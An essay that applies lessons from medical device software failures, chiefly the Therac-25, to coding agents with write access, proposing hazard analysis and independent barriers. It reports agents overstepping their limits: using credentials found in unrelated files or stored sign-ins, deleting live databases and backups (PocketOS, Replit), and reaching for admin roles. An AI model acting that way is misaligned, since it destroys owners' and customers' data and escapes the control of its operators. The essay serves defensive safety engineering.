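# Lessons from medical device software failures for autonomous coding agents

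## Medical device software and coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands, edits files or calls services to do software work. Many people now give these agents write access, the ability to change or delete a system's data, code or settings, and some agents have destroyed live data with it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 199 verified incidents from January 2025 to October 2026, 72 of which caused real-world harm. In one, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a single command that tore down the live systems of the teaching site DataTalks.Club.

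Medical device software has a much longer record of causing harm than coding agents do. Radiation therapy machines, infusion pumps and clinical software have injured and killed patients through software faults, and engineers and regulators responded with rules on design, testing, reporting and recall. Which of those practices apply to an agent that can change a critical system depends on how similar the two kinds of software are. A critical system here means one whose failure or data loss would seriously harm people or an organisation.

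### What the devices do

A radiation therapy machine accelerates electrons into a high-energy beam that destroys tumours. The electron beam treats shallow tissue, and the machine converts it into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. The Therac-25, which Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold from late 1982, did both. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, its software accepted the prescribed treatment from the operator, set up the machine and monitored its state. The software also turned the beam on at the operator's command, and off when the treatment ended or a fault appeared. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

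An infusion pump delivers fluids such as nutrients, insulin or painkillers into a patient's body in controlled amounts. A trained user enters the rate and duration, and software controls the pump accordingly. Newer "smart" pumps also warn the user when a setting falls outside specified safety limits, according to *Infusion Pumps*, an overview by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A modern pump can have more than 100,000 lines of code, and the same software runs the screen, the pumping mechanism and the main safety functions. Insulin pumps now also take instructions from phones, which adds another place where faults can occur. *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture*, a 2025 paper on checking device designs, describes a phone app that drained an insulin pump's battery so fast that the pump shut down early, and users reported 224 injuries.

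Unlike radiation machines and infusion pumps, electronic order entry software doesn't deliver treatment itself. Clinicians type orders for drugs, tests or appointments, and the software sends each order to whoever must carry it out. It is usually part of an electronic health record and often checks doses, allergies and drug interactions. PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer from a US patient-safety site, cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which prescribing errors were 48% less likely with electronic orders than with paper ones. The effect on patient harm is less clear.

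Order entry can also fail silently, with no error message or other visible sign. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA OIG, 2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes how the department's new health record sent thousands of orders to an "unknown queue" that clinicians could not easily see, without alerting them. One lost order was for follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. According to the report, nobody scheduled the appointment, and the patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand.

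### How a coding agent works

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems and describe each as a language model plus a "harness", the conventional program around the model. The harness runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the user's task, along with relevant files and earlier results.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command or a file edit.
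3. The harness checks whether the action may run, carries it out and returns the output to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

A model's tools are the actions it can take. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system in the study, needs roughly 100 lines of code and has one tool, a command line. Claude Code has 43 tools. The gap in power is smaller than the gap in tool count, because a command line can start almost any other program on the machine, including programs that can delete databases.

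Which systems a command can affect depends on credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and saved sign-ins that another system accepts as proof of authority. An agent can often use any credentials it can access. Wang and colleagues used invented data to recreate offline an incident in which an agent had accessed Australian government health portals. They ran five current models three times each, and in 14 of the 15 sessions the agent used a sign-in stored in the browser to get into pages it was not meant to see.

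An agent with write access and the right credentials can delete records, remove cloud servers, change who may log in and deploy new code to the public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists some near misses among the company's own staff. In one session, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both attempts.

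Permission settings determine which actions a coding agent can take without asking the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several modes for Claude Code. Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network connections. Another mode accepts file edits without asking, and a planning mode holds back edits until the user approves a plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, while bypass mode skips nearly all checks. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions, though Anthropic warns that it "does not guarantee safety".

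Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that a sandbox sets technical limits on which files and networks a command can reach, while an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing those limits.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) ranks these safeguards from weakest to strongest: a written instruction in a project file is a preference, a permission rule is a control, and a sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. A line telling the agent never to touch the live database is a written instruction, the weakest of the three.

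### Terms from device safety

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The Therac-25 had a rotating turntable that placed equipment in the beam's path, and one hazard was having the X-ray beam on while the turntable was in the wrong position. For a coding agent, a hazard may be software tests that connect to the live database.

An *interlock* is a mechanism that blocks an action unless a safety condition holds. For the Therac-25, the condition is that the machine may fire the X-ray beam only when the turntable is in the flattener position. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) uses this condition as a test case for software that checks designs. An *independent barrier* is an interlock that still works when the software or agent it guards against fails.

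*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means checking that it does what its users need in real use. A pump that delivers exactly the rate on its screen passes verification but fails validation if nurses on a busy ward keep entering the wrong rate because the screen confuses them. After reviewing adverse events and recalls across many pump makers, FDA (2014) concluded that better verification and validation of designs could prevent many injuries.

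The second kind of check probably deserves more attention than it gets. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective on the accidents, that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, meaning the code did what its specification asked but the specification was wrong. She gives no count, so this is an experienced investigator's judgement. If she is right, verification alone will miss most of the faults that hurt people.

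*Postmarket surveillance* is the collection and analysis of evidence of harm after a product is in use. Much of that evidence comes from *adverse event reports*, which tell a regulator that a device may have caused or contributed to harm, or malfunctioned in a way that could. A *recall* is the correction or removal of a product already in use, so a recalled device may stay where it is and get a repair, a new setting or a new label. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines three classes:

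- Class I: there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death.
- Class II: the product may cause a temporary or reversible health problem, or there is a slight chance of serious harm or death.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause any health problem or injury.

### How the United States oversees devices

The FDA regulates medical devices both before and after they go on sale. FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes three device classes. Class III devices are the most tightly controlled, although for recalls Class I is the most serious. Most Class I devices need no premarket notification. Most Class II devices need one, called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which takes longer and requires the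 manufacturer to submit clinical data. Quality system rules cover how manufacturers design, make, store and service their products, and since 2 February 2026 they have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality management. After sale, manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Companies start most recalls themselves. The FDA reviews the plan, assigns the recall's class and closes the recall once it is satisfied. It can also order a recall but has rarely needed to.

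This arrangement is an incomplete model. In 2017, Leveson judged US regulation of device software weak and faulted the FDA for putting more emphasis on reporting adverse events with radiation machines than on preventing them. She noted that radiation overdoses like those from the Therac-25 were still happening.

The recorded harms take very different forms. TechTarget's *Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety at Risk* reported the VA figure below, which comes from the department's own clinical review.

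| Device | What failed | Recorded harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, 1985–1987 | Software carried safety functions that separate hardware had performed on an earlier model | Six massive overdoses, some fatal, from 11 installed machines | Leveson and Turner |
| Infusion pumps from many makers, 2005–2009 | Software defects, confusing controls, mechanical and electrical faults | About 56,000 adverse event reports; 87 recalls, 14 of them Class I | FDA |
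| Tandem insulin pump phone app | The app drained the pump's battery | 224 reported injuries | *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* |
| VA electronic health record | Orders went to a queue that clinicians could not easily see | 149 adverse events, two of them major | TechTarget |

### How far the comparison goes

Medical device software and coding agents both act on the world, and most of the harm they cause is accidental. Of the 72 agent incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. The agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database that the test system shared with the live site. Security tools that look for an intruder's instructions don't detect such failures, but device engineers have worked on this kind of failure for decades. The catalogue covers only incidents that someone made public,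 so the exact share could be off, but it would have to be far off for accidents not to be the majority.

Operators come to trust both medical devices and coding agents. A Therac-25 technician told a patient who had just felt a burn that a burn was not possible. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Most prompts are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of misplaced trust. In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers might have been more careful on their own systems, and Anthropic published the result to argue for its automated reviewer.

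A weakness in one model reaches everyone who uses it, just as a fault in one phone app reaches every pump the app controls. Wang and colleagues recreated 96 reported incidents and ran agents based on five current models through them. The agents repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, against at most 1% in matched versions without the hazard. For 208 of the harmful sessions, the researchers returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. Only 14 of the 208 were rare slips. An agent may seldom meet a given hazard, but when it does, it tends to repeat the mistake.

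That finding also bears on the most obvious objection to the comparison, that device code is fixed while an agent's choices vary between runs. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In a rebuilt version of that incident, current models did vary, wiping the records in about half of the sessions. One clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety, and even 15 are compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%.

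Device software and coding agents differ less in predictability than they seem to. Fixed code can also behave erratically. The Therac-25 accidents were caused partly by race conditions, faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order. Agents, in turn, are more predictable than their reputation suggests. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. When Wang and colleagues ran ten of the incidents through Claude Code and Codex as sold, nine produced no harm and the tenth produced harm in all six sessions. These are small numbers from simulated settings, but the results suggest that an agent's surroundings are worth engineering, much as a device's are.

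The difference in harm is harder to dismiss. Device failures injure people, while agent failures so far have most often destroyed data, which was the main harm in 32 of the 72 real-world incidents. A good backup can reverse a deletion, but nothing can reverse an overdose. Rules as strict as those for a Class III device would be hard to justify for an agent that edits a company's test website. But the severity of a failure depends on the system it affects. The VA's unknown queue harmed patients solely by misplacing records, and an agent with write access to a hospital's order system could do the same.

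The last difference may matter most in practice. A pump has one intended use, so its manufacturer can study that use before sale and a regulator can compare the pump with earlier ones. The same coding agent may fix a typo in one task and reconfigure a payment system in the next. Leveson argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on where it runs. Flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 had done no harm on the earlier Therac-20, whose hardware blocked the dangerous states. A vendor's general testing therefore cannot show whether an agent is safe on a particular server. Whoever grants the write access has to do part of the work that a device manufacturer does before sale, starting with identifying what the agent could reach and damage there.

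## Listing what the agent could harm before it gets access

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the maker of the Therac-25, analysed the machine's hazards with a fault tree in March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose. A fault tree starts with a feared event, such as too high a dose, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Analysts assign each failure a probability and combine these to estimate the probability of the feared event.

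According to Leveson and Turner, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It also assumed that the computer could fail only because of faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The fault tree gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 100 billion) and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. AECL justified neither number, and under its own assumptions both could describe only hardware failures. The two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, happened because the software mishandled a quick change of mode.

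Another of AECL's numbers directly misled a hospital. In July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a patient. AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position and changed that part of the design. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000-fold. Yet AECL admitted to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software.

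That December, a woman treated in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The hospital staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that the machine could not have caused the damage and that it apparently knew of no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff had not believed the accelerator could malfunction. They reconsidered only after the machine overdosed a second patient there in January 1987.

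### What device makers must do now

Device makers now follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. ISO confirmed the current third edition (ISO, 2019) in 2025. A maker has to identify a device's hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk from each one, control the risks and monitor whether the controls work. The standard requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set acceptable risk levels, so each maker has to decide what risk it will accept and write that down.

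The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the definition of harm includes damage to property as well as injury, so the method needs little change to cover a destroyed database.

*Supporting Risk Management for Medical Devices via the Riskman Ontology and Shapes* (2024) describes risk analysis as a list of chains, each running from a hazard through events and a hazardous situation to a harm. For a pump that delivers a strong painkiller, the drug is the hazard, and a software error that multiplies the rate by ten is the event. The hazardous situation is a patient connected to the pump while it runs too fast, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. Manufacturers often calculate the overall probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the chance that the hazardous situation arises and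 P2 is the chance that it then causes harm.

A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how makers develop device software. It sorts software into three classes by the harm that remains possible after safeguards outside the software have done their work. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device regulation, summarises them:

- Class A: the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or outside safeguards make the risk acceptable. The maker documents requirements, system tests and release.
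- Class B: the software could contribute to an injury, but not a serious one. The maker also documents the software's architecture and more of its testing.
- Class C: the software could contribute to death or serious injury. The maker also documents the detailed design.

Software that a maker hasn't classified counts as Class C. When setting the class, the maker must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. This assumption serves only to set the class, and the Johner Institute says that manufacturers tend to overlook the sentence explaining this. Even so, a maker can't get a lower class by arguing, as AECL did in 1983, that a software failure is very unlikely.

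A maker can get a lower class by adding a safeguard outside the software and showing that it works. The safeguard could be a motor that physically cannot turn too fast, a second software system on its own hardware that checks the first and intervenes, or a user who checks a value before anything acts on it. A monitor inside the same software may reduce the risk, but it doesn't lower the class. By the same logic, a coding agent would get a lower class if its database account couldn't delete anything, but not if it were only instructed to spare the live database.

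These classes come from the current version of the standard, published in 2006 and amended in 2015 (IEC, 2015). A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). In July 2026, the Johner Institute thought its publication might slip to 2029.

### How STPA works

Fault trees look for parts that fail. If Leveson is right that most software accidents come from code that did what its specification asked, a search for failures will miss them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of her work, looks for unsafe commands instead. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, set out the chain of steps, which would run like this for the Therac-25:

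1. **Losses.** List the outcomes that nobody can accept. Here, radiation injures or kills a patient.
2. **Hazards.** List the hazards that could cause those losses, such as the X-ray beam being on with the turntable out of place. (ISO 14971 would call this a hazardous situation.)
3. **Control structure.** Draw who or what commands each part, and what information comes back. The operator commanded the software, the software commanded the beam and turntable, and switches reported the turntable's position.
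4. **Unsafe control actions.** Take each command and ask when it would create a hazard. There are four types to check: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Turning on the beam before the turntable is in place is an error of timing.
5. **Constraints.** Turn each unsafe action into a rule and decide what will enforce it. The beam must stay off unless the turntable is in position.

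The method is thorough and slow. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to draft the analysis and requires an entry for every combination of controller, command and type, or a reason why the combination doesn't apply. In their runs, it listed 45 to 183 unsafe actions per system. A team could use such a tool to analyse its own agent. But the paper warns that language models may cite standards that don't exist or write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", so someone who knows the system still has to check every line.

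Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to agents. They start with the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and define the violation of each value as a loss. In their example, an agent resolves calendar clashes for a user who has booked treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals the reason, although no attacker is involved and each tool works as designed.

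From losses like this one they derive requirements, and then rules precise enough for a program to check. One rule keeps private event details out of emails to people who weren't invited to the event. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change. The rules fall into four groups:

- A *blocklist* forbids certain actions.
- A *mustlist* requires certain actions.
- An *allowlist* lets safe actions run without asking.
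- A *confirmation* list sends doubtful actions to the user.

Something other than the agent has to enforce these rules, by checking each tool call before it runs.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified model of a system for sequences of steps that violate a requirement. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the agent had no rules to follow. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful, but weaker evidence about how they would perform in a real deployment. Alloy checked only sequences up to a set length, and the model assumed every piece of data had a correct privacy label. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

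They also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general one. Coding agents are general, so a team has to narrow the agent's task before analysing it, for example from "helps our developers" to "runs migrations on the orders database".

### A worked example: database migrations

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to run its database migrations. A migration is a scripted change to a database's structure, such as adding a column, and it often also rewrites data. The shop starts by listing every credential the agent could use, including any that nobody meant to give it.

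| Credential | Why it is there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Test database login | To try out migrations | Every table in the test copy |
| Live database owner login | To run migrations | Every live table, with the power to delete customers, orders and payments |
| Cloud key | To take a backup before each migration | The database server and its backups, including the power to delete both |
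| Code repository token | To save migration scripts | The main branch, which the shop deploys automatically |
| Developer's saved cloud sign-in | Left over from other work | Everything that the developer can administer |

The cloud key is the most dangerous entry on the list. The shop added it as a safety measure, but it lets one bad command destroy both the data and the backups.

The losses to avoid are the permanent loss of orders and a long outage. Three hazards could lead to them: live data is missing or wrong and no usable backup exists, the live code expects a different database structure, or a migration locks the orders table so customers can't buy anything. In the control structure, the developer gives the agent a task, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database returns output. This structure has a gap, because ordinary output may look the same whether the agent is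 connected to the test copy or the live database.

The shop then works through the four types of unsafe action. A full analysis would have many more rows.

| Type | Unsafe action | Constraint | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command given | The agent deletes a live table that it has mistaken for a test table | No script may delete live tables or data unless a named person has approved that script | A migration service, which runs only listed kinds of statement and holds the rest for approval |
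| Needed command not given | The agent rewrites live data without taking a backup first | No live migration may start without a recent backup that has passed a restore check | The migration service, which asks the backup system directly |
| Wrong time or order | The agent removes a column that live code still reads | A column may go only after every version that uses it has stopped running | The deployment system, which holds the script until then |
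| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent abandons a migration halfway, or lets it lock the orders table for minutes | A migration must finish within a time limit or leave the data unchanged | The migration service, which cancels at the limit and has the database undo partial work |

The first row changes the design because in PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, the power to alter a table belongs to its owner, who can also delete it. No permission setting would let the agent add columns but not delete tables, so the agent shouldn't hold the live login. The migration service holds it instead and runs scripts on the agent's behalf. The service also gets a new cloud key that can create backups but not delete them. The shop removes the old key and the leftover sign-in from the agent's machine and requires a person to approve changes to the main branch.

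Details like these depend on the system. MySQL, another common database, saves each structural change immediately, so it can't undo a half-finished migration the way the last row requires. A team using it would need a tested script to reverse each change, or a backup to restore.

### Why a harmless outcome doesn't prove a safe setup

Some teams already give agents the kind of access on the shop's original list. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran a command that deletes a table on a live system. Both times, it was a scratch table that the developer had recently made and planned to rebuild. The company lost no data and, under its own rules, had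 no incident to investigate.

The tables were safe to delete only because of the task that day. The same command would also have deleted the customer table, because no control checked whether a table was scratch or critical. The Therac-25 in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first known serious accident, then fatally overdosed two patients within three weeks. The dangerous sequence of keystrokes was rare, so two years without a known serious accident didn't show that anything would stop the beam when an operator typed it.

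Salomon and colleagues would therefore record the setup as a weakness, with an owner and a deadline, even if every command so far has been harmless. For this team they recommend read-only access to live systems by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and separate authorisation before any change to a live database's structure. Someone then has to test every affected machine to confirm that the block works. The three work for a security company, Bluebear Security, and haven't released the underlying records. The case therefore isn't evidence of how common such setups are, but their reasoning doesn't depend on that.

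### Whether to estimate a probability

The shop's tables don't estimate how likely the agent is to make each mistake. This is consistent with Leveson's argument that nobody can assess the probability that a specific software flaw will cause a serious loss, and that anyone who knew enough about the flaw to try could fix it instead. She writes that in every accident she investigated or read about over 30 years, a probabilistic assessment had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen. But she looked only at systems that had accidents, so her evidence leaves out assessments that turned out to be right.

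Engineers often reply that they can't make decisions without estimates. A team with a limited budget has to know which safeguard to build first and how reliable it must be. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes an IEC standard under which engineers set a target probability of dangerous failure for each safety function. For example, if a protection system should have to act no more than once a year, the equipment it guards may fail dangerously no more than once a year, or about 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If the owner will accept one accident in 1,000 years, the protection system may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act.

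Leveson answers with the example of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. SUBSAFE bases safety decisions only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and excludes probabilities about the future. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and lost none that SUBSAFE covered in the following 54 years. An organisation can therefore make hard safety decisions without probabilistic forecasts. We can't tell from this record whether excluding them made submarines safer, because the Navy tightened much else at the same time.

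The engineers' case is also weaker for software than for hardware. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that hardware engineers use measured rates of random failure, while software engineers apply stricter development methods to meet a stricter target. The software figure is therefore a target, not necessarily a measured rate.

AECL treated such a figure as a measurement when it analyzed the Therac-25 again after the accidents. It gave every software failure the same rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, based on the software's past performance. In *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article, Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming one failure rate for everything that can go wrong with a car. They say the fault trees were still useful for showing which combinations of failures could lead to harm. AECL based two of its most important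 safeguards on a code review instead. A consultant found no faulty path in the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex to give much confidence in that result, so AECL added interlocks that didn't depend on the computer. In 1983, AECL had rated the chance of an energy selection failure at 1 in 100 billion.

Leveson's argument is stronger for the coding agent itself, because a mistake rate measured over many runs covers only the hazards the team thought to test. A low rate is therefore a poor reason to leave out protection against an irreversible loss. The engineers' reply is stronger for safeguards such as backups, which do a narrow job that a team can measure.

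The shop can set ISO 14971's P1, here the probability that the agent deletes a live table, to 1. This assumes the agent will eventually do it, which is stricter than the standard requires. The shop can then estimate P2, the probability that a deleted table is lost for good, by practising restores. If 1 restore in 50 fails, P2 is roughly 2%, and the shop can weigh that against the cost of a second, separate backup.

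## Placing an independent barrier between agent and system

A team that assumes its agent will eventually run the worst command it can has to rely on the barrier between the agent and the database to protect the data. The Therac-25 had very little hardware between its software and the patient. The earlier Therac-20 added a computer to an older accelerator for convenience and kept that machine's mechanical interlocks and protective circuits. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left much of that hardware out. According to Leveson and Turner, this was becoming common because companies thought hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense or trusted software more.

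The 11 installed Therac-25s gave six massive overdoses. Investigators traced both accidents in Tyler, Texas, to one coding fault and the second accident in Yakima, Washington, to another. Nobody has established which faults caused the other three overdoses.

### Two faults in the Therac-25's code

The machine's turntable had three positions. For electron treatment, it held magnets that spread the beam to a safe concentration. For X-ray treatment, it held a target that turned the electrons into X-rays and a "flattener" that evened out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed roughly 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. The third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off while the turntable was there.

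The danger was therefore that the machine would fire an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in one of the other two positions. The turntable was in the electron position in Tyler and the mirror position in Yakima.

On 21 March 1986, the operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for "e", electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, which showed the right prescription and "beam ready". Several parts of the program ran side by side and passed information through shared variables, and they handled her correction differently:

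1. After she entered "x", one routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
2. During that wait, the program was supposed to watch for edits. It watched only while a certain flag was on, and it turned the flag off after the first magnet instead of the last.
3. The operator finished her correction within the 8 seconds. The routine never registered it and kept the X-ray settings.
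4. A different routine, which controlled the turntable, did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Nothing in the program compared the beam settings with the turntable's position, so the machine fired.

Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. The machine's radiation sensors couldn't measure such a strong beam correctly and registered an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue and the machine fired again. Three weeks later, the same edit led to a fatal overdose in a second patient.

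AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first accident and couldn't reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and found that the fault depended on typing speed. He had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will.

The Yakima fault was in a different part of the program. On 17 January 1987, an operator there used the mirror position to line up a patient, then gave the "set" command to return the turntable for treatment. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran its setup routine several hundred times, adding 1 to a counter on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero.

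The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. He tried twice, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

If the timing of the key press is random, each press has a 1 in 256 chance, or about 0.4%, of falling in the gap. Over 100 presses with the turntable out of place, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is 1 − (255/256)¹⁰⁰, or about 32%. A tester who tried ten times would have had less than a 4% chance of seeing the fault, and would have needed about 177 tries for an even chance.

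Both repairs were small. For Tyler, AECL had the program turn the flag off after the last magnet, and added a variable to show whether the operator was still editing. For Yakima, it had the program set the counter to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding to it. Neither repair would have prevented the other accident. In February 1987, an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other faults that could seriously injure someone.

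### What the same bug did on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 had the same Tyler bug as the Therac-25. After the Therac-25 accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the bug on the Therac-20 that his centre used for teaching. He had noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the bug and blew the fuses.

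On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and wouldn't let the beam turn on when something was wrong. The software bug it shared with the Therac-25 blew some fuses at one centre but harmed no one. The two machines differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is unusually direct evidence that the barrier prevented injuries, because the circuits physically stopped the kind of beam that injured patients on the Therac-25.

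The fuses also concealed the fault. They had been blowing ever since the centre got the machine, but nobody asked why until patients had died after treatment on a different model. A barrier that keeps tripping is evidence of a fault behind it, which a team ignores if it only resets the barrier.

### The hardware AECL added in 1987

After the second Yakima accident, the FDA concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe. It declared the machine defective and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until the company made changes. The final plan included three kinds of hardware protection:

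- **Single-pulse shutdown.** The old software shut the beam off only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. It did act in Tyler, but too late. The new circuit stopped the beam after one high pulse without going through the software, and only administrative staff could reset it.
- **Turntable potentiometer.** This sensor showed the operator where the turntable was, independently of the switches that the computer read. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended one in September 1985, and Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock that November. AECL fitted neither at the time.
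- **Turntable interlocks.** One kept the beam off when the turntable was in the mirror position or between positions. Another, connected to a bending magnet, required the target and flattener to be in place for X-rays.

No single item on this list covers every failure. An interlock that blocks only the mirror position would have stopped the Yakima overdose but not the Tyler overdoses, where the turntable was in a permitted position that didn't match the beam. The bending magnet interlock was the one aimed at that mismatch.

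AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second accident in Yakima if the company had installed them by then. This is the maker's own judgement, but it is plausible because a circuit that reacts to a dangerous pulse works whichever bug produced the pulse. The circuit therefore also protected patients from faults that nobody had found, whereas fixing the Tyler code protected them from only one fault.

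### Four tests of a barrier

The faults and repairs suggest four tests that apply to any barrier, whether it guards a patient or a database.

An independent barrier sits on the path of the action, so every route to the harm has to pass through it. AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. That closed one route, but the following January AECL had to warn users that some other editing keys could start the beam if pressed at the wrong moment. A circuit on the beam itself protects against this error whichever key triggers it.

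An independent barrier doesn't depend on the agent. The Therac-25's turntable check in Yakima was part of the program it was supposed to guard against, and a counter in that program disabled it.

**The barrier fails to a safe state.** In the Yakima code, zero meant there was nothing to check, so an overflow to zero allowed the beam. If zero had meant "position not yet confirmed", the same overflow would have briefly delayed treatment.

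The agent can't reset or remove the barrier. On the old machine, the operator could resume treatment after most errors by pressing one key. The single-pulse circuit stayed off until someone with separate authority had looked at it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

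The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system deleted the volume after a single request, without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database along with the volume's backups.

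The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that some rental companies had no records for the people arriving to collect their cars. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS appeared to have several layers of protection, and each failed at least one of the four tests.

| Safeguard | Why it didn't stop the deletion | Test it failed |
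|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | The agent itself had to follow them | Doesn't depend on the agent |
| Separate test environment | The token also worked on live systems | Sits on the path |
| Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions | It covered the website's dashboard but not requests sent by programs | Sits on the path |
| Railway's check on each request | It carried out any request with a valid token | Fails to a safe state |
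| Backups of the volume | The same request removed access to them | Agent can't reset or remove it |

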